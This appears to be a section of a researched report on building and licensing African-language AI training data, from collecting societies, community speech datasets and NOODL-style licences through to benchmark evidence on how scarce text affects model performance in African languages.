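Members also need to be able to leave the society or license their work themselves. If a Yoruba publisher can license its own archive directly while remaining in the pool, the society has to offer better terms than the publisher could get alone. A publisher that must hand over exclusive rights for decades to join can't license its archive elsewhere, even when the payments stop. A speaker who signs away a recording for one payment has the same problem.

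Whether developers get any text in a language also matters to its speakers. A collecting society could pay out 90% of its income and still harm them by setting a price that only one company would pay, or by selling only the largest English titles because they were easiest to sell. An annual report that listed sales by language, as well as by member, would show whether text in each language was being sold.

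Regulators can write most of these safeguards into a licence, but they also have to enforce them. Kenya's October 2025 licence conditions covered the membership list, the authority to manage works and the artists' 70% share. Eight months after the conditions took effect, the board suspended one of the two societies that had accepted them.

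## Can community-built datasets replace unlicensed web text?

Speakers and local researchers can also create new text and recordings, which avoids the search for the owners of existing material. Masakhane's members did so after they gave up the JW300 corpus, and funders have since paid for far larger collections. These datasets work well for speech software, but for languages with a sizeable presence on the web, they contain much less text than a web crawl. The people who make them also disagree about whether companies should get them for free.

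### How researchers make a dataset

Masakhane's best-known dataset is used to train software to find names in text. For the first version, speakers of ten African languages marked the people, organisations, places and dates in news sentences (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021, *MasakhaNER*). The second version covers 20 languages (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022, *MasakhaNER 2.0*). According to *HausaNLP* (2025), the Hausa part grew from 2,720 sentences from the Voice of America to 8,165 from the Nigerian outlets Kano Focus and Freedom Radio.

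Annotators often disagree. Kano Pillars is a football club, but one person may mark "Kano" as a place while another marks both words as an organisation. Researchers therefore give the same sentences to several people and measure how well they agree, often with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of cases in which two annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. When annotators label names in a news article, even careless ones agree most of the time, because most words are not names. If they agree on 95% of words and would agree on 85% by chance, kappa is 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or 0.67. A team with a low score usually rewrites its instructions and tries again. Masakhane offers a free annotation tool that calculates agreement, and a handbook with templates for consent forms and licences.

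Speech datasets take more people to build. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes about 3,000 hours of recordings in five Kenyan languages (Dholuo, also called Luo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali). Local organisers, often respected figures in their communities, recruited about 4,700 speakers. Many recruits distrusted the project at first. They did not want to share their identity and phone numbers, and they expected cash as soon as they finished recording. The team used the personal details only for payment and labelled the recordings with anonymous codes. Speakers had to read the terms and consent before opening an account in the recording app.

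In about a fifth of the recordings, people read sentences aloud. In the rest, they spoke spontaneously for up to 90 seconds, answering a question or describing a picture. The app checked for background noise before it accepted a recording. Reviewers then rejected 1.5% to 5% of the read recordings and 6% to 17% of the spontaneous ones, depending on the language, nearly always because of poor sound. Transcribers typed out the spontaneous speech word for word and marked where speakers switched languages. Other staff checked 10% of the transcripts a second time to give developers a reliable standard for testing.

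The team released the result on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, under the CC BY 4.0 licence. The licence lets anyone reuse the data, including for profit, if they credit the creators. Users first fill in a request form, which gives the team a record of who takes the data.

### What a dataset costs

Wanzare and colleagues publish their pay rates but no total budget. Speakers earned 2,000 Kenyan shillings ($16) for each hour of recording that passed review, and transcribers earned 5,000 shillings ($38) an hour. The speakers' pay came to about $48,000. If the transcribers' rate is per hour of audio, transcribing all the spontaneous speech would cost about $89,000, bringing the total to around $46 for each hour in the dataset. The full cost must be much higher, because the project also paid for reviewers, travel, venues, staff and software. Omino called the budget for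 a 3,000-hour South African collection "crazy".

Read speech avoids the cost of transcription but adds the cost of supplying sentences to read. An hour of approved recording takes 800 to 1,000 sentences, and the Kenyan project paid 10 shillings for each new one. That comes to 8,000 to 10,000 shillings an hour, four or five times the speaker's pay, though the cost per hour falls if several people read each sentence.

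Teams can avoid this expense by using text that already exists. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025), the South African collection, covers seven languages and drew the sentences that speakers read aloud from Wikipedia, a government magazine, a farming magazine and manuals for goat keepers. Masakhane's annotators worked on sentences from news outlets. A licensing requirement would therefore affect community datasets too, since a team would need permission to publish passages from Kano Focus. But getting permission for a few thousand sentences from one outlet is much easier than getting it for a whole web crawl.

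### How the totals compare with the web

The largest collection comes from Google. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes over 14,100 hours of speech that five African partners, including Makerere University and the University of Ghana, collected between 2021 and 2024. AfriVoices-KE and Swivuriso are the Kenyan and South African parts of the African Next Voices programme.

| Dataset | Hours of speech | Languages | Funder or organiser | Licence |
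|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAXAL | Over 14,100, of which about 2,340 transcribed | 27, including 8 with studio recordings only | Google | CC BY 4.0 |
| AfriVoices-KE | 3,005 | 5 | Gates Foundation | CC BY 4.0 |
| Swivuriso | About 3,000 | 7 | African Next Voices | CC BY 4.0 |

Wanzare and colleagues also list NaijaVoices, with 1,800 hours of Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, and the older Kencorpus, with 177 hours of Swahili, Dholuo and Luhya.

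Comparing speech with web text requires converting hours of audio into words. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) recorded 10 hours of people reading Xhosa, about 39,000 words, or 3,900 an hour. Many African languages have long words like Xhosa's, so this is a reasonable rough rate. The three datasets in the table and NaijaVoices would then hold about 40 million words in 34 languages, an average of about 1.2 million per language, counting only the transcribed part of WAXAL and assuming that the other three have full transcripts. By comparison, FineWeb2 has 570 million words of Swahili alone.

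By contrast, the Kenyan team may already have produced more written Luo than FineWeb2 contains. The team had transcribed about 317 hours of spontaneous speech, which at the Xhosa rate is about 1.2 million words. FineWeb2 has 2 million tokens of Luo, perhaps 1.1 million words.

For a language like Swahili, matching the crawl this way would take about 146,000 hours of recording, ten times as much as all of WAXAL. At the Kenyan rates for speaking and transcribing, this would cost roughly $8 million, which a large developer could afford. Finding the speakers would be harder. The Kenyan project got an average of 40 minutes of usable speech from each person, so matching the crawl would take more than 200,000 people, and they would soon be describing the same pictures as each other.

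### What community data can and cannot train

Community datasets are most useful where web crawls contain almost no usable data. A speech recognition system learns from recordings matched to accurate transcripts, and few websites publish those in Kalenjin or Wolaytta. Developers usually fine-tune a general speech model, which means training it a little further on the new recordings. Diack and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the WAXAL dataset, and word errors fell by more than half in two of them.

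Community-built datasets are also good for testing. A test needs only a few thousand examples, but they must be correct, and the model must not have seen them in training. Wanzare and colleagues keep 5% of their data hidden for this purpose. They also never put the same speaker in both the training and test data, so a model can't score well by learning a particular voice.

A dataset in one language can also help with neighbouring languages. *Natural language processing for African languages* reports that name-finding software scored an average of 14 points higher in a new African language when its developers first trained it on the best-suited language in the dataset instead of English.

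The four collections are too small to train a general language model on their own. They contain 40 million words, or roughly 75 million tokens, while the small English models in Fan and colleagues' opt-out experiments each trained on 100 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many. A developer who wants to build a Zulu chatbot from community data therefore has to start with an existing model, most likely one trained on a web crawl. Community data can reduce the amount of crawled Zulu text a developer needs, but it can't remove the need for a crawl.

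Community-built datasets also cover a narrower range of subjects than newspapers do. The Kenyan team gave 40% of its data to farming and food because it expected farmers to be important users. Descriptions of maize fields in Kalenjin teach a model how people talk about maize, but probably not who governed Kenya in 1982.

The speakers also aren't a cross-section of the population. About 64% of those in AfriVoices-KE had been to college or university, in a country where most adults have not. Swivuriso has no recordings from anyone over 60 in Sesotho, Setswana or Ndebele. Software trained on these voices may work worse for an elderly farmer than for a student.

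Community-built datasets can replace web data for speech and for the smallest languages, which have very little text online. For Swahili or Amharic, they supplement crawled text, and losing that text would still weaken models.

### The argument over open licences

The team that makes the recordings can normally choose their license, but its funder often makes that choice. Omino says many funding agreements require CC0, under which the owner gives up all rights and anyone may use the data without crediting its creators. The big recent collections use CC BY, as do MasakhaNER and some of Masakhane's other datasets. The difference is small for a company, because CC BY requires only credit.

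Critics object to both licences. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, point out that an open licence offers the same terms to a Nairobi start-up and a global technology company, though only the company has the computers and staff to use the data quickly. In a story they use to illustrate the danger, four African researchers build a dataset in 20 languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A technology giant turns it into a translation tool and prices it so high that the schools and start-ups that contributed can't afford it.

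The story draws on its authors' conversations with African researchers between 2019 and 2024, but its characters and company are fictional. It explains what people fear but doesn't show how often it happens. An obvious reply is that copying a dataset does not use it up. The four researchers still have their data, and a school that can't afford the new tool is no worse off than when no tool existed.

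In *noodl*, a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski (2026) argues that the company with more resources reaches African customers first, so a local product that might have been cheaper or better never finds a market. This would make the worry more serious. Omino adds that these companies sell to governments, which are among the few large buyers of such software. Local products could well fail this way, although neither author gives an example.

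Okorie and Omino also rely on *Blind SA*, a 2022 ruling in which South Africa's Constitutional Court held that copyright law must take account of how it affects people who can't read ordinary print. The court reasoned that treating everybody identically can be unfair to people in different situations. This comparison supports better terms for African users more than it supports charging everybody else, because the court was removing a need for permission and Okorie and Omino want to add one.

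Restrictions can also hurt African researchers. Marivate and colleagues note that researchers in poorer countries have trouble getting restricted datasets. They released Swivuriso, which Okorie co-authored, under CC BY. Wanzare led the creation of both an open dataset and a restricted one in the same language. The people involved evidently don't think they have to side with either open or restricted access.

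### What the NOODL licence requires

Okorie, Omino and their colleagues wrote an alternative, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL). "Nwulite Obodo" is Igbo for something like "building up the community". They launched the licence in Dakar in September 2024, according to *NOODL*, a summary by CIPIT, the research centre that Omino heads. Koros and Ogonjo (2025) describe its five sections in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*.

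| Section | Main terms |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | The ordinary recipient is a citizen and resident of a developing country. |
| 2. Scope | Recipients in developing countries may use, change and share the data there, free of charge. Anyone who gets it from them has the same rights, and nobody may add restrictions. |
| 3. Conditions | Users must credit the creators and share adapted versions under the same or a similar licence. Before sending data to a richer country, they must verify where the recipient is. Users outside developing countries must pay or provide another benefit before using the data. |
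| 4. Warranties | The provider offers the data as it is and accepts little liability for it. |
| 5. Termination | A breach ends the permission, but a user who corrects it within 30 days can get it back. If a country stops counting as developing, its users have five years to comply before they become liable. |

A developing country is any country the World Bank does not class as high-income. Tarkowski points out that this includes China, home to some of the largest AI companies, so Google would have to offer a benefit but Alibaba would not. If the World Bank moved China into the high-income group, its companies would still have the five-year grace period. A Kenyan doctoral student in Berlin is a citizen of a developing country but not a resident of one, so she may face the same terms as a German company.

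Accounts of the licence disagree about whether a Kenyan start-up that builds a product on the data may sell it in Kenya. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell only outside Africa and the developing world, and so not to their own communities. Koros and Ogonjo repeat this, but they cite an explanatory leaflet for it and the licence itself for the other conditions. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. CIPIT's summary does not mention one either, only that the data must stay in developing countries. Omino has said that African developers get the data on CC0 terms.

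In a dispute, the wording of the licence would count for more than an article about it, so the start-up can probably sell at home. A ban on local sales would also be strange in a licence meant to help local companies. But the licence's drafters have published the stricter reading, so a careful lawyer would want the dataset's owners to confirm in writing that they don't share it.

The benefit that companies in rich countries owe is just as unclear. Okorie and Omino suggest money, access to computers, or joint work with the people who made the data. The licence lets each provider decide, so a company can't know what it will owe until it asks.

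### A simpler licence with a fee

Rajab and colleagues at the South African company Lelapa AI and its partners based the Esethu licence partly on NOODL. Anyone may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under a standard Creative Commons licence. Commercial users need a separate agreement and pay a fee, which the owners waive for African entities. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. The waiver would cover the Kenyan student in Berlin if she started a company and held most of it, but it would not cover Alibaba.

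The contract requires the owners to spend all the proceeds on new data in Xhosa or, if they agree, other African languages. Speakers then benefit through paid work but don't receive a share of each sale.

Rajab and colleagues project that the first dataset, the 10 hours of Xhosa, could grow to 893 hours in a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the dataset cost to make, grows by 20% each quarter and is spent on new recordings. At the same cost per hour, that revenue would pay for only about 1.6 new hours in the first year. Reaching 893 hours would take the equivalent of about 550 customers, each paying at that rate. They report no sales.

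### Have protective licences brought anything back?

Dholuo is the best place to look, because companies can get recordings of it under three different licences.

| Dataset | Hours of Dholuo | Licence | What an American company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriVoices-KE (Dholuo part) | 723 | CC BY | Credit |
| Common Voice | 120, of which 30 validated | CC0 | Nothing |
| DhoNam | 51 | NOODL | A benefit that the community chooses |

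Common Voice is Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings, and the Dholuo figures come from Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*. DhoNam was the first dataset in a trial of NOODL that Maseno University ran in Kenya. The university explains that communities that have been exploited in the past may see little appeal in giving data to foreign companies for nothing. Representatives of the Dholuo community chose NOODL after attending workshops on licensing. Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025) reports that 59 speakers then recorded the sentences in October and November 2025.

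The community has little bargaining power, because a company can get more than 800 hours of Dholuo elsewhere without negotiating. The company could also make its own version of DhoNam. At the Kenyan project's rates, 51 hours of reading and 26,000 new sentences would cost about $3,000 before staff and travel, far less than the $20,000 assumed earlier for clearing a single source. The cost of recording the same language independently therefore limits what a community can charge. That cost is higher for a large and varied collection, since WAXAL took three years, and higher still for tapes of performers who have died.

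A company that skipped DhoNam would leave out about 6% of the recordings in the table. If the researchers had put all 894 hours under NOODL, the Dholuo-speaking community would have had serious bargaining power, but it could also have kept most of the language out of a model. A collecting society that represents most of a language's writers could do the same.

The DhoNam page is milder than the licence. It says companies in developed countries "are encouraged" to form partnerships that help the community, for example with scholarships or translation tools. A company could read that as a request and give nothing.

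Few others have adopted these licences. In April 2026, Tarkowski described NOODL as a licence with one dataset, a slight undercount. Mozilla Data Collective's *FUB-Narratives* (2025), a set of Fulfulde stories and poems from taped performances, uses it, as does the platform's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), a collection of some 350 English clips from Ugandan radio. The platform also lists 2,154 lines of Mada, a language of Cameroon, with French translations. All of these are very small, and the three large CC BY collections hold more than 300 times as much speech as DhoNam and the Xhosa dataset combined.

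There seems to be no public record of a payment, a donation of computing time or a partnership that resulted from NOODL or Esethu, or of a company that dropped a dataset because of either licence. This may be because both licences date from 2024 or later, or because companies simply use the open data.

Some datasets carry conditions beyond those in their licences, which makes them harder for a careful developer to use. NOODL allows sharing within developing countries and forbids added restrictions, yet the DhoNam page tells users not to share the dataset at all. The Fulfulde page permits only research and scientific use, a limit the licence does not impose. Datasets under open licences can have the same problem. A 70-hour collection of Luhya speech carries a CC BY label, which allows commercial use and copying, but Mozilla Data Collective's *ddd-kenya-luhya-70hrs-asr* (2026) limits it to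 research and bans copying without written permission. A company's lawyers could reasonably decide against using any of these datasets.

Okorie and Omino accept that a licence for public data is hard to enforce, and they want governments to set a standard that all AI developers must follow. If American courts decide that training is fair use, a company in California could train on DhoNam without accepting NOODL's terms, unless it had agreed to them when it downloaded the files. If the law required a licence for training, the community could insist on a benefit. A rule that makes crawled text harder to get would also strengthen licences like NOODL.

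These licences can also lead people to release data they would otherwise keep private. Researchers in an earlier project produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. Rajab and colleagues report that the researchers could not release the data because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the people who made it. Without a protective licence, the dataset stayed private, which is worse for any developer than paying a fee to use it.

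### When a community says no

Some communities may not want outsiders to train on their data, whatever terms companies offer. Supporters of data sovereignty, the idea that a people should control data about itself, consider that a legitimate decision. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, wrote its own guardianship licence because it believed that by giving its data away "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world". Tarkowski treats that licence as an important forerunner of NOODL.

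Communities can have practical reasons for refusing to share data. Okorie and Omino note that farming data may include the boundaries of people's land, which could help someone take it. A voice recording can be used to imitate the speaker, which DhoNam forbids. Some stories or rituals may be meant for only part of the community. A better chatbot does not obviously make up for these harms, particularly if the people at risk would have to pay to use it.

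It is harder to say who may refuse on a community's behalf, because nobody owns a language. The 59 speakers in DhoNam can set conditions for their own voices, but they can't decide for more than four million other Dholuo speakers, some of whom would rather have software that understands them. Anyone who disagrees with the group can record elsewhere, a choice speakers did not have with JW300. More than a thousand Dholuo speakers recorded for AfriVoices-KE, for example.

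Refusal matters most in a language with a few hundred speakers. If most of them decline, a company has nobody else to record, and its models will keep performing poorly in that language. This mostly harms the speakers, which is a good reason to leave the decision to them.

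## How much does missing data lower a model's competence?

The best AI models now answer exam questions in Swahili and Yoruba almost as well as in English. Smaller models do much worse. Most African languages appear in few tests or none. Experiments show that a model can learn to read and write a language from a fairly small amount of text, but it learns much less from that text about the countries where people speak the language.

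### The gap between English and African languages today

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page reports how its Claude models score on Global-MMLU, a version of the MMLU exam in 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score.

| Claude model | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 94.0% | 87.0% |
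| Best model listed in October 2025 | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Weakest model listed in October 2025 | 64.7% | 46.1% |

Anthropic's October 2025 figures used a different translation of the exam, which may explain some of the improvement but is unlikely to explain most of it. The weakest Claude model at that time got less than half its English score in Yoruba, while the weakest now gets 87% of its English score.

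The exam is a narrow measure, though. A model can read a question in Yoruba, work out the answer from what it learned in English and pick one of four options, without having to write Yoruba or know anything about Nigeria. Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lugha-Llama* that some MMLU subjects lean towards Western and American knowledge.

Small open models from 2024 did little better than guessing on the exam in African languages. On a version that people had translated into those languages, Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, scored 61.4% in English but only 34.6% in Swahili, 31.4% in Hausa and 30.8% in Yoruba. Guessing would give 25%.

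Models are worse at grammar than their exam results suggest. *AfriSUD* (2026) tests whether they can label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 85.7% of words correctly in Swahili, 77.0% in Yoruba and 64.9% in Xhosa. With five worked examples, its Xhosa score rose to 81.0%, so part of the problem was probably unfamiliarity with the labelling scheme. Without examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 80.2% across nine African languages, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 76.4% and the older GPT-4o averaged 72.3%.

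Swahili and Yoruba are the only languages of sub-Saharan Africa on Anthropic's page. Academic benchmarks cover many more, but mostly with older models. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 15 tasks across 64 African languages. Every large model tested, including GPT-4o, performed worse than smaller models trained for a single task. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sahara, a benchmark covering 517 African languages, though not every task in every language.

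The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes a test, run in many languages, of whether GPT-4o replies in the user's language. It did so reliably in Swahili, but in the smaller languages Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara it often refused or switched to English. Newer models probably do better.

### Does the amount of text explain the gap?

Models usually perform better in languages with more text. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* ranked 14 African languages by how much text they have in FineWeb2, and again by how close GPT-4o's score in each language came to its English score. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

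Fourteen languages are too few to settle the question, and there are exceptions. In *AfriSUD*, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in Wolof (88.9%) than in Swahili, although Swahili has well over a hundred times as much text. Scores in Amharic were almost as high as in English on topics but fell sharply on translation. A language with a lot of text also tends to have more schools, better test questions and more paying users, and any of these could raise its score.

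Experiments that add text to a model give better evidence. In continued pretraining, developers take a finished model and train it further on new text. Yu and colleagues did this with Qwen 3.5 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using text in 20 African languages along with code and mathematics. They then tested it in five other African languages: Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof. Its average score was 32.0, compared with 32.3 before.

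They also trained a version on the same material plus text in 30 more languages, including these five, and it scored 48.6. The new text came to only 302 million tokens. The five tested languages had between 11 and 42 million each, with an average of about 23 million tokens, or perhaps 12 million words, which is roughly 120 novels. The team trained on the text five times.

| Test in the five languages | Without text in the language | With it |
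|---|---|---|
| Translation | 24.1 | 56.3 |
| Recognising what a user wants | 32.4 | 61.4 |
| Sorting texts by topic | 56.0 | 75.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 36.8 | 51.6 |
| School mathematics | 8.1 | 21.1 |
| Exam knowledge (guessing gives 25) | 32.7 | 37.7 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (guessing gives 33) | 33.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 32.0 | 48.6 |

Nearly all the gain is in tasks that depend on understanding the language, while exam scores rose by only five points. Similarly, in the same paper, Yu and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on about 22 billion tokens of mostly African web text. Its translation score rose from 52.5 to 65.8, but its exam score fell from 48.2 to 46.7. The exam score recovered when they added code, mathematics and translated English text to the training data.

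Buzaaba and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on another 10 billion tokens, mostly in 16 African languages. Its average exam score across the 16 African languages tested rose only from 30.0% to 33.2%, but its score on AfriQA, a set of questions in African languages, rose from 20.1 to 34.2. Five of the languages in the exam were missing from the training text, and scores in those barely changed. The Ewe score, for example, went from 26.0% to 25.8%.

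Extra training text helps less if the model already does well in the language. Gemma 3 12B averaged 66.8 in Swahili across Yu and colleagues' tests before the extra training and half a point less afterward. In Yoruba, its average rose from 43.6 to 54.6. Qwen 3 14B, which had been trained on very little text in African languages, gained 14 points in Swahili, 27 in Yoruba and 34 in Hausa, but the same training lowered its English score from 83.4 to 79.9.

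### Why a small language runs out of text

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments to see how much models gain from more text in different languages. They measured a model's loss, which falls as it gets better at predicting the next token. Their basic equation is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the size of the model, D is the effective amount of training text, and E is the error that remains however large the model and the corpus become. The researchers estimate the other constants from the results. The fitted curves for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili were almost parallel, so doubling the text helps a Swahili model about as much as it helps a French one, as long as the extra text is new.

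Swahili developers soon run out of new text and have to repeat what they have. Suppose a corpus has U different tokens and the model reads D tokens in total, going through the corpus more than once. Longpre and colleagues count this as worth

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

tokens of fresh text, where λ sets how fast repetition loses value. If λ were 1, reading a corpus five times would be worth 1.98 corpora of fresh text, and no amount of repetition could be worth more than two. A developer can stretch a small corpus this way, but can't restore one that has lost 95% of its text.

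Simple tools need much less data. Eiselen and Gaustad (2023), in *Deep learning and low-resource languages*, trained embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) for Afrikaans, Zulu and Sepedi. They started with 10,000 paragraphs and kept doubling the amount, then used the embeddings in software that labels parts of speech. Flair, a method that processes text letter by letter, did about as well with the smallest samples as the other methods did at their best.

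Zulu needed far more text than Sepedi because Zulu often uses one written word where Sepedi uses several. The Zulu corpus had 16.3 million words, and each of its 489,000 distinct words appeared about 33 times on average. In the smaller Sepedi corpus, the average was about 110. Losing the same amount of text would probably reduce a model's competence in Zulu more than in Sepedi.

The Afrikaans corpus had 430 million words, partly because publishers had supplied text under restrictions on sharing it. The Zulu and Sepedi corpora contained no such text. If developers must get permission to use text, a language with established publishers starts with this kind of advantage.

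A study in the *Proceedings of Resources for African Indigenous Languages (RAIL) 2026* extended the comparison to ten South African languages with corpora of different sizes. It tested four kinds of embeddings on labelling parts of speech and finding names. Flair did best overall, and GloVe, which stores one fixed list of numbers for each whole word, did worst. Labelling parts of speech only requires choosing among about a dozen classes, so neither study can show how much text a chatbot needs.

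### What can replace missing text?

**Related languages.** A model might learn Lingala partly from Swahili, since both are Bantu languages. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, two versions of Qwen 3 gained 4.4 and 2.7 points in African languages they had not trained on, and most other models gained nothing. Those gains were far smaller than the 16.6 points that came from training on text in the languages themselves.

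Longpre and colleagues found that training a model on one language improves its performance in another more when the two share a script or a language family. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 they compared. They also estimate that a developer who quadruples the number of languages in a model and makes it 1.4 times as large can use 32% less text per language without losing quality. That reduction wouldn't make up for a filter that removes nearly all of a language's text.

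The choice of partner language also matters for narrower tools. In a paper in the RAIL proceedings, Idris, Eiselen and Mitra transferred software from several languages to five African ones. Choosing partners by geography worked best for finding names and labelling grammar, and any sensible method beat choosing at random.

**Translated text.** Buzaaba and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate 130 million tokens of educational English web pages into Swahili. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on another billion tokens in different mixtures and tested it on the Swahili exam.

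| Training text | Swahili exam score |
|---|---|
| Swahili web text only | 41.0% |
| 60% Swahili web text, 40% English educational text | 42.6% |
| Translated educational text only | 43.8% |
| 60% Swahili web text, 40% translated educational text | 46.0% |

Training on machine-translated pages led to higher exam scores than training on real Swahili pages, which suggests that the Swahili web text was poor or covered the wrong subjects. But the exam was translated from English, so text translated from English was likely to help. The result might differ on a test about Tanzanian elections or Swahili proverbs.

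Yu and colleagues' training data included 324 million tokens that GPT-4.1 had translated into 17 African languages. They compared three pairs of Gemma 3 training runs that differed only in whether they included this text. Adding it changed no score by as much as two points and lowered several slightly, although they credit it with consistent improvements. Their evidence for code and mathematics data is much stronger.

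Translation also depends on the text it is supposed to replace. GPT-4o can write Swahili because OpenAI trained it on a lot of Swahili, most of which probably came from the web without a licence. If the law kept that text out of the next model's training data, the model's translations would get worse. Translation is weakest for languages like Fon, in which GPT-4o often could not hold a conversation. Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen, also in the RAIL proceedings, asked commercial models to write new text in Hausa and Fongbe (another name for Fon), and the models needed strict instructions to keep other languages out of their Fongbe answers.

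Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces called tokens, produce more tokens for African languages than for English, so the same passage costs more to process and takes up more of the model's context window. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measures how many tokens each language needs relative to English.

| Tokenizer | Amharic | Yoruba | Swahili | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 9.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
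| Llama 4 (Meta) | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| o200k (OpenAI) | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Meta cut the number of tokens needed to encode Amharic by about two thirds between versions, and a developer can do this with very little Amharic text. The reduction for Yoruba was much smaller. These figures measure token counts, and a better tokenizer may raise test scores only slightly if the model was trained on little text in that language.

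Without extra African training, Gemma 3 averages 40.3 on Yu and colleagues' tests at 4 billion parameters, 54.8 at 12 billion and 60.7 at 27 billion. The 25 billion tokens of extra training raised the 12-billion model's average to 58.8, a smaller gain than moving to the 27-billion model.

Model size did not help much where African text was missing. Qwen 3 14B scored 40.3, the same as a Gemma model less than a third of its size that had seen more African text. After the extra training, Qwen reached 63.6 and scored higher than Gemma 3 27B. A strong model can evidently make good use of African text, but it still needs some. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports that extra training raised even a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from about 9 to 72 on a 100-point measure of Swahili translation, close to Google Translate's 76.

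High benchmark scores do not always carry over to other uses. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared several models as tutors for English speakers learning African languages, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The models Yu and colleagues had adapted did worse than the originals. *AFRILANGTUTOR* suggests this is because the adapted models' extra training included code, mathematics and synthetic text, and focused on African languages although the tutoring was mostly in English.

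### Knowing a language and knowing a country

A model may write good Swahili and still know little about Tanzanian law. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to separate language skill from local knowledge. Nigerian researchers wrote 100 questions in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin about official statistics, such as fertility rates and census methods. The team translated the questions into English, adapted them to Britain and the United States, and tested eight models on them.

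| Language of the question | About the US | About Britain | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yoruba | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

On average, models answer about half as many questions correctly in Yoruba as in English. Even in English, they score 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria. Language alone made a difference when eight models were asked for the age range of the women in a 2024 Nigerian health survey (15 to 49). All eight answered correctly in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yoruba.

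Models differ more than the averages show. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 keep nearly all their knowledge of Britain and the United States when the question is in a Nigerian language, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 keep about a third. Nigerian facts are difficult for all of them. The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, score between 66% and 79% on Britain and the United States but no more than 31% on Nigeria in any language. Language skill is therefore no longer the main problem for the best models on these questions.

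N-ATLaS, an 8-billion-parameter model that its Nigerian developers adapted with equal amounts of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba data, scored 12% in Hausa and 6% in Igbo. Low scores are unsurprising because it is much smaller than the other models, but its training in Igbo evidently gave it little knowledge of Nigeria.

Afolabi and colleagues also had the models give their answers in English to questions written in Yoruba, and scores rose by only 1.9 points. They conclude that a model that fails in Yoruba doesn't know the fact. That goes too far, because the models still had to understand the questions in Yoruba. The low scores on questions asked in English are better evidence that the facts are missing.

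The test covers a narrow set of facts. Of the 100 Nigerian questions, 81 come from a single survey report, which appeared in 2025 and may be too recent for some of the models. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models did no better on questions about the 2006 census, but there were only three. Models also struggle with numbers regardless of region. The paper cites research on American counties in which models answered 56.8% of narrative questions and under 15.5% of numerical ones.

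The results are very different for more familiar facts. The team asked Claude Opus 5 6,689 questions in English about all 54 African countries. It answered 97.7% correctly on politics, 95.8% on culture and 26.0% on statistics. The politics and culture questions are mostly about subjects such as leaders, capitals and landmarks, which many websites mention. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) supports this pattern. One of the models it tests, Velvet-14B, correctly answered 66% of the trivia questions about Africa and 59% of those about Europe. Trivia writers presumably choose the best-known facts about a place.

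Poor language skill can still be the bigger obstacle with everyday customs. Afolabi and colleagues contrast their results with those from Afri-MCQA, a set of 7,500 cultural questions and answers that native speakers wrote in 15 African languages. Models failed on it mostly because they did not understand the language.

None of these tests covers law. A Tanzanian land regulation is probably more like a survey statistic than the name of a capital city, because it appears in a few official documents and hardly anywhere else. If so, even the best models are likely to be unreliable on it, in Swahili or English.

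Copyright did not cause the gap in statistics, since every figure in the test is public and crawlers can already copy the reports. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models learn poorly from tables inside PDF files. They recommend letting models look up the figures, which would also remove the need to train on them.

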